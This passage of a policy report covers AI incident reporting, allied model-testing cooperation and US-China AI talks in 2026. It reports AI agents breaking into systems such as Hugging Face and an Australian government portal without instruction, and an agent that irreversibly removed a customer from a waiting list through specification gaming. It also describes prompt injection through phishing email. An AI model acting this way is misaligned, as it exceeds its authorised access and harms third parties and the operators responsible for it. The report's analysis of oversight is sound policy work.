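Criminal law doesn't fill the gap. The June order told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access. A developer whose agent broke in unprompted probably had no such intention. A victim could still sue for negligence, but would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the losses.

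The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because the act's definition covers events such as deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but that guidance isn't binding.

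A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have made little difference in several of these cases. Anthropic told the victims three days after identifying the July incidents, and told the Philadelphia police within a couple of weeks of detecting the false tip. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew what the model had done. Shorter deadlines would have helped Australia, but the other victims would have gained more from a rule requiring developers to monitor their agents during tests.

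### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI that reports to him and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency
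- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office

The Force's first case was Anthropic's visa applications. On October 9 its leaders said in a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026) called the requirement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

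The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. It cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord that several of them signed at the White House in late September. Trump has called that accord "morally binding". So although the administration describes reporting to the Force as compulsory, the law probably doesn't require it. A company with federal contracts may still not want to risk failing to report, particularly after the Commerce Department's export directive in June took two models offline.

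The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. At the meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

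Michael is designing the system companies will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He also handled the Pentagon's failed contract talks with Anthropic and wrote the risk memorandum against the company, so Anthropic has some reason to wonder how he would use a candid report. It would be better for the reports to go to an official with no role in buying AI.

On October 16 NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that is more precise than the Force's statement. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance also covers near-misses. The agencies ask companies to keep logs that are hard to tamper with and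 to find the cause of an incident before restarting a system. The Hugging Face attack would easily fit the definition of a control incident, and so would the agents' earlier behaviour in May if it was significant enough.

### Would compulsory reporting discourage candour?

Hoefer points out that a useful report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor also wants to learn. Companies have some reason to fear that such a report will be used against them. In the week that OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the Force, can also take companies to court.

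The fear is a stronger argument against careless use of reports than against a duty to report. Without a duty, a company has the most reason to stay silent about incidents that nobody else has noticed. Suppose reporting a break-in would cost a developer $5 million in legal fees and lost sales. Staying silent would cost $20 million if the truth came out, but with a 10% chance of that, the average cost would be $2 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would raise that average to only $2.1 million. A penalty of $50 million would raise it to $7 million, making reporting cheaper than silence. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting to $1 million would also make reporting cheaper.

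Companies don't always calculate this way. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims had missed, and OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of what its agents did and how they reasoned. But OpenAI chose the groups and limited their review to July 7–13, which left out the warnings in May and June. Voluntary disclosure also depends on a company's mood and finances, so one about to sell shares or renew a contract may be less forthcoming.

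Aviation rules combine a duty to report with some legal protection. American airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The law bars the board's conclusions about the cause from lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use the facts. Pilots can report lesser mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

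AI companies could have a similar arrangement. They would have to send the victim and a government agency a short factual notice, within 72 hours for example, while their later analysis of their own mistakes would have some protection in court. They could report near-misses to a confidential system, since they otherwise have little reason to disclose them. The protection should not remove liability for the harm, because the victim would then bear the loss from the developer's error.

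Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Force urged agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. But federal agencies can't stop Alabama's attorney general from issuing a subpoena or Hugging Face from suing, so broader protection would need an act of Congress.

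## How do allied governments share the work?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal, but the company and its logs were American. Allied governments are often in this position because most frontier AI companies are American, while people use their models almost everywhere.

### What allies can pool

A company can block some kinds of sharing between governments but not others.

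| What allies can share | Does a company have to agree? |
|---|---|
| Testing methods | No, an institute can share the tests it writes |
| Test results | Often, because the tester may have promised to protect the company's secrets |
| Threat warnings | Not if they come from a state's own intelligence; usually yes if they come from a company's customer records |
| Security standards | No, though following them is usually voluntary |
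| Access to models | Yes for a closed model, unless a law compels it; no for an open-weight model |

Allies need to take the most care when sharing test results. Every ally benefits from knowing that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but the exact prompts used in the test would also help a criminal. Thurnherr (2025) suggests that the British and American institutes sort what they know into what to share with other institutes, what to withhold, and what to consider case by case. A company may also be less willing to hand over a model for testing if it expects many other governments to see the results.

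The UK has made several agreements of this kind with individual allies. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint testing, shared access to models and staff transfers among the terms of the US agreement. Two newer pacts are more modest. Their main terms leave out access to models, which Britain would struggle to promise because American companies own them. The British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to exchange testing practices, research findings and information on what frontier models can do (UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) adds coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, though the two governments have only agreed to explore these.

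### The network of government institutes

In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

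The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The network now concentrates on how to measure a model's abilities and leaves each government to decide what to do about them. This narrower role probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

Shared methods matter because two competent testers can get very different scores from the same model. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each hacking task on any independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%, while one that allows five will report about 67%. A minister who sees only these two figures might think they describe different models.

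The network has run three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method and in how each team ran the model could change the results.

Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and both people and an AI model graded the answers. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others and the AI grader's reliability also varied, which an American agency testing only in English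 would have missed.

The third exercise, later in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led on hacking. The institutes tested open and closed models on public benchmarks, mainly to study how to run such tests, and drew few conclusions about the models. The participant lists for the second and third exercises include every member except the United States.

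The first two tests used only open-weight models, so no company had to give permission. The network does not appear to have published a joint test of an unreleased frontier model. The closest equivalents are the tests the British and American institutes ran together in 2024, when both had agreements with the developers.

Since then the network has mostly written guidance. It published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*) and finished its first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. That document is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark, record the settings, and keep adjusting the test until the model performs as well as it can (the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice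 and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

Individual members also published advice in Seoul. The French institute recommended first working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. The Canadian institute argued for sharing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding jailbreaks and data on hacking or weapons. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in a later model's training data. The network plans to focus on agents next.

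### The six-agency guidance on agents

Cybersecurity agencies have gone further than the institutes in telling organisations what to do. On May 1, 2026, six of them published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). The six were the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the NSA from the United States, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. These five countries already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance.

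The guidance deals mainly with agents built on large language models, which inherit those models' weaknesses. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a phishing email that cause an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware (Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026)). An agent can act on such instructions, whereas an ordinary chatbot might only give a bad answer.

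The agencies address suppliers as well as users. They advise developers and vendors to build in several layers of defence and strict access controls, so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* gives separate advice on designing, deploying and operating agents.

Organisations that use agents get the more restrictive advice:

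- Introduce agents in stages, and only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.
- Never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems".
- Monitor agents continuously, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions.
- Consider whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the task is worth doing at all.

These are recommendations, and the guidance itself creates no penalty for ignoring them. Governments may not find them easy to follow. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had already hired companies to develop agents for national security missions, which are not low-risk.

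In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that, while carrying out a user's request, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The user had not explicitly approved the removal. The directorate linked the case to the guidance's warning about specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that its user didn't want. Good advice to the supplier's customers would not have helped the person who lost a place, who was neither the supplier nor the user. People in that position depend on the supplier's safeguards and on the security of the system that the agent enters.

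### Shared trials of military autonomy

Allies have produced a few results on autonomous military systems, mostly through AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the UK and the US. In April 2023 the three countries ran drones and ground vehicles together in southern England. AI models on the machines detected and tracked military targets, and the teams retrained models while the drones were flying and transferred them between the countries' systems. Later that year, in Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack.

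Defence ministries led these trials, which probably made exchanging models much easier than it would be with commercial frontier models. The published accounts include little about how often the systems made mistakes, so they are better evidence of compatibility than of reliability. NATO instead bought a version of Palantir's Maven in 2025, which helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets. This gave NATO a common tool quickly, but members other than the United States now rely on one more American supplier.

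### Access that depends on Washington

The export directive of June 12, 2026 showed allies how suddenly they could lose a frontier model. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The directive made no exception for allies. Soon afterwards, some European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit in France. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion.

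After the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, Anthropic resumed plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. A company can also limit access at the government's request without a formal order. In late June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI launched the model broadly after officials approved the wider release in July.

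Britain then had trouble getting new models to test. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's shorter explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it offered only to some American organisations.

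The American reason is partly persuasive, because a model that finds flaws in one country's software can expose that country before anyone has repaired them. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software. UK AISI also has a good record of finding weaknesses that American developers want to fix, so keeping it out disadvantages the United States too.

The request lasted 17 days. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that testing would continue but warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In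 November OpenAI, at least, gave the institute access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

The US framework of August is unpublished, and whether it restricts sharing with foreign governments is still unclear. Conner listed this among the open questions two days after the reversal. Since the June order lets US agencies see a model before other partners, the framework could delay a foreign institute's access without banning it. The quick reversal suggests that officials have discretion over foreign access, which is better for Britain than a ban but doesn't assure it of access to the next model.

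UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it relies on companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. It earns that goodwill by finding weaknesses in models before release and by offering free testing software, Inspect, which other national institutes and independent evaluators use, including some in the US. When Anthropic held back Mythos from general release in April, UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

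Its lack of power may even help it get access to models. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. A British law could secure access to models on sale in the UK, but it might also make companies more guarded. It also would not stop the US government from telling an American company to keep a model in the United States.

### Options for states without a frontier company

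Most governments can't offer a testing institute of that quality. They can improve their position in several ways, but none removes their dependence entirely.

Some allied governments can bargain with things AI companies need. The EU has a large market and binding powers under its AI Act, which give it leverage over models that companies want to sell in Europe, but much less over models offered only to American organisations. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips use. Neither country is known to have traded this position for access to a frontier model. Stopping supplies would hurt their own companies first, and ASML relies on American parts for its machines.

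Cooperation on energy and money has brought clearer results. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the US announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to the Emirati company G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The Emirates gained computing capacity under American security conditions, and Washington still controls the supply of further chips.

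A second option is to develop a model, alone or with others. In 2026 a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and Chile's president presented Latam-GPT, a Latin American model. RUSI thinks the June cut-off encourages such projects but doubts that they will bring full independence. One reason is that a state that pays for one leading model must spend again to keep up. Several states could share the cost, but they would then have to agree on where to keep the weights and who could use them in a crisis. Smaller projects can still be worthwhile for languages that the large companies neglect.

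Downloading an open-weight model is the cheapest way to get a capable model that no one else can switch off. In hacking ability, open-weight models are now four to seven months behind the leading models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute. RUSI reports that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's model in Africa and Latin America.

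This replaces some dependence on Washington with dependence on Chinese developers, who could stop publishing new weights. The user also has to supply the chips and the safeguards. A lag of a few months matters a good deal to a team defending a power grid against an attacker with a newer model, though it matters little to a tax office.

Governments can also try to buy access with some assurance that it will last. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Such a promise has some value, because courts can block government measures quickly. In its separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic won a court order against most of the government's measures 17 days after it sued. But the June export restrictions lasted only 18 days, so a court order might have come only slightly before the Commerce Department lifted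 them. No contract with a company can overrule an export directive, so the assurance would have to come from the US government.

Washington has a commercial reason to promise allies notice before it cuts off their access to American AI models. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) argues that the June directive undermined the administration's own programme to promote exports of American AI. An agreement might guarantee 60 days' notice except in an emergency, though the US would decide what counted as an emergency.

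A government that buys access to American AI models would be wise to keep an open-weight model installed as a reserve. Suppose a hospital system's American model finds 50 serious software flaws a month and the reserve finds 30. If access were cut off for a month, the hospital system would miss 20 flaws with the reserve and all 50 without it.

Middle powers can also call meetings. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain, which is due to chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants a deal that year to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. Prime Minister Andy Burnham can set the agenda and offer British expertise in testing, but an agreement would have little effect unless the United States and China, both G20 members, accepted limits on their own companies.

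## What have rival states agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither has accepted a binding limit on the AI it may build or use, and Russia has agreed to even less.

Agreements between states can be graded as statements, procedures or binding limits. A statement records what governments believe or intend. A procedure commits officials to an action, such as holding a meeting or sending a warning. A binding limit is a legal duty not to build or do something.

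| Date | US-China result | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks on AI in Geneva | Procedure, since lapsed | Nothing obliged the next US president to continue them |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement | Leaves out the systems that advise the person deciding |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Procedure | No public record of the round planned for November |
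| September 2026 | Incident channel | Procedure | Unpublished terms |
| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communication | Procedure, promised | The militaries agreed only to conclude it "as soon as possible" |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Statement | Only the American side has described it |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*), which suggests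 Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of managing its relations with Washington.

The meeting produced no joint text. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). In August 2024, a Chinese account of talks between Foreign Minister Wang Yi and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, suggested there would be a second round (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). The second round had not taken place when President Joe Biden left office in January 2025.

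At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one sentence affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. Before the 2026 dialogue began, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Lima statement required little of either country, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a launch. The United States, Britain and France had already said much the same in 2022. The Lima statement also doesn't limit how much a leader can rely on AI when making the decision. A president might have eight minutes to respond when an AI warning system reports incoming missiles and recommends a counterattack. A launch would be consistent with the statement even if the president did little more than believe the system, because a person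 would still have made the decision. Officials in either country can still cite the statement against colleagues who want to automate more of the process.

The Geneva channel did not survive the change of president, and neither did the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead it.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017 (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Four days after the visit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the newly announced channels were.

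Sources told Reuters that the United States and China were preparing for talks in September, their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). But when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, they mostly discussed trade. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence about AI in its text. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

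One advantage of having the Treasury lead the AI talks is that Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and can both speak for their presidents. But a treasury doesn't test models or command weapons, and the negotiators have to split their time between AI and tariffs. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. If it collapses, the AI talks could stop too.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. He told Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The White House published its list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own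 in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
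| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts have the same substance and most of the same wording, which suggests that officials negotiated the passage together. The deadlines differ slightly, so a meeting in late October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one.

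The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. This probably does little harm for now, but an official who took the term to mean only AI beyond human ability could decide that an ordinary AI agent running out of control in a ministry's network didn't count. A formal agreement would need a definition that means the same in English and Chinese.

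According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. For autonomous weapons, the memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because the armed forces operate the weapons and would be the first to know about a malfunction. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, thought the emphasis on military dialogue and working-level contact could make the relationship more durable than the leaders' friendship alone would (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*).

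Outside experts expected modest results. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard "to take aggressive action together". Trump said around the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

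### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the incident channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

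Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced further chip restrictions. They met for about an hour and also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to the official Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The account uses that term only for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

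The next day, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

These are different commitments. The first would cover a drone that selects a single truck as its target, while the second would cover only large operations, which no army is likely to start without a human order. The first would be hard to reconcile with Pentagon policy, which permits weapons that choose their own targets under certain conditions, unless a person counts as "involved" by switching the weapon on. There is no agreed text, so nobody outside the room can tell which commitment the leaders meant, or whether they noticed the difference.

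China does not appear to have confirmed either version by early December. Its account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. By contrast, both governments had published the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. Reports also mentioned "minimum guardrails", and the Reuters article carried by AsiaOne mentioned "other safeguards", but neither government has published a list of them. Bessent's account may be accurate, but it is one participant's summary of a conversation.

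The leaders could have put the point in writing that same day, when they also met Vladimir Putin. The declaration from that meeting, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and none mentions AI. In it, the three states repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They do not repeat the Lima sentence, although the declaration was an obvious place to get Russia to agree to it.

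Even the nuclear talks have a poor starting point. New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China has less reason to accept limits, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent's speech described what he expected, so it is not evidence that officials later met. Neither government appears to have published a date, a list of delegates or a result for a separate session. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. In the latter case, the leaders would have had to fit the exchange on testing practices that Bessent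 had announced into an hour that also covered many other subjects. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What a working incident channel needs

The channel is meant for incidents like the one in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent entered a government portal without permission. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, the ministry would see an intruder using American computers. A scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that states could mistake AI malfunctions for deliberate attacks. She thinks a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic and recommends narrow steps, including a way to communicate about incidents.

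A warning could help Chinese officials judge whether an intrusion is deliberate. Suppose the officials who find the intruder think there is a 30% chance that it is a deliberate attack, and that Washington reports 80% of real accidents within a day but would disguise an attack as an accident 20% of the time. If a notice arrives, the chance of an attack falls to about 10%. If none arrives within a day, it rises to about 63%. A channel therefore makes silence more alarming, so a country that agrees to one has to be able to use it. If Washington sent false notices as readily as true ones, the estimate would stay at 30% whether or not a notice arrived.

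To work, the channel needs answers to four questions. The table compares what is public about it with two Cold War precedents.

| Question | Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Staff who must deliver messages promptly to the head of government | Naval attachés in the two capitals | Not public |
| What counts? | Any emergency, as the leaders judge it | Collisions and other incidents between ships or aircraft | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
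| How soon? | No deadline for a reply | Usually 3 to 5 days' notice of dangerous activities | Not public |
| What follows? | Whatever the leaders decide | Yearly review by the two navies | Not public |

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would have to give the other. Bessent's word "serious" is the only public hint of a threshold since then. The governments may have settled more in private, and some details, such as telephone numbers, should stay private. The definition of an incident should be public, because companies can't report incidents unless they know what counts as one.

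The person who answers has to be able to reach an AI company in the middle of the night and get a usable reply. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took about a week to find evidence that its agents were responsible. Had the victim been a Chinese hospital, an American duty officer could not have told Beijing the cause during that week. Under a two-stage rule, the officer could still have sent one notice that American companies were checking their records and another once somebody knew the cause.

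If states reported every odd event through a channel, the people monitoring it would soon lose interest. But a definition as narrow as the one in the American state laws would probably have excluded all the known break-ins of 2026. A reasonable threshold would be to report any case in which an agent, without being instructed to, enters a system of the other country's government, armed forces or essential services.

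After the notice, the victim mainly needs technical help. The sender could name the accounts and addresses the agent used, confirm that the company has stopped it, and preserve the logs. Both sides would have a reason to withhold details, because the sender might reveal how its model breaks in and the victim might reveal how weak its defences were.

### The hotline and its limits

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments signed a short memorandum to set up a direct communications link, which they opened that August. The link used a pair of teleprinters, though journalists often picture a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the leaders time to think and the translators time to translate accurately.

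The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, and the US Navy launched aircraft towards the scene. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an American attack. An AI channel has a similar purpose, but unlike Johnson, who knew what his aircraft were doing, a president may not know what a company's agent is doing.

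A Danish bulldozer and a Finnish farmer's plough each cut the hotline's cable. More seriously, the hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but it couldn't settle a real dispute or stop a leader from sending a false message. When Jimmy Carter protested over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

In 2013, the United States and Russia set a closer precedent by agreeing to send warnings about serious hacking incidents over a link between their nuclear risk reduction centres. The Obama administration made proper use of the link in October 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the presidential election, but the complaint did not end the dispute.

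### Incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships harassed each other through much of the 1960s. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with two Soviet warships on successive days. The navies negotiated an agreement to prevent such incidents, and the governments signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

Unlike the hotline memorandum, the Incidents at Sea Agreement set binding limits, although it didn't restrict how many ships either side could build. It barred captains from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks, hindering their formations or throwing objects towards them. It also introduced signals so that crews could explain what they were about to do. The navies met every year to go through complaints, which kept most complaints away from politicians and newspapers. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said the frequency of incidents was "way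 down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The agreement worked partly because captains on both sides disliked collisions and could see who had caused one. But it covered only the high seas, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters Moscow regarded as its own. It also did little about submerged submarines, one of which surfaced under the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in 1984.

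In AI, the equivalent of a captain is often a company engineer, and the intruder may be hard to trace. The yearly review would be easier to adapt to AI. Officials from both countries could go through the past year's incidents, including the minor ones, without waiting for a crisis.

China's record on crisis communication is discouraging. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, and US diplomats tried for hours to reach a senior Chinese official. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing tends to treat contact as a favour and withhold it in protest when relations are bad, which is when Washington most wants it.

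Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 over the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan but resumed them in 2024, whereas an improvised channel might not have restarted. Similarly, a participant in the unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run for seven years says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that those talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

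### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

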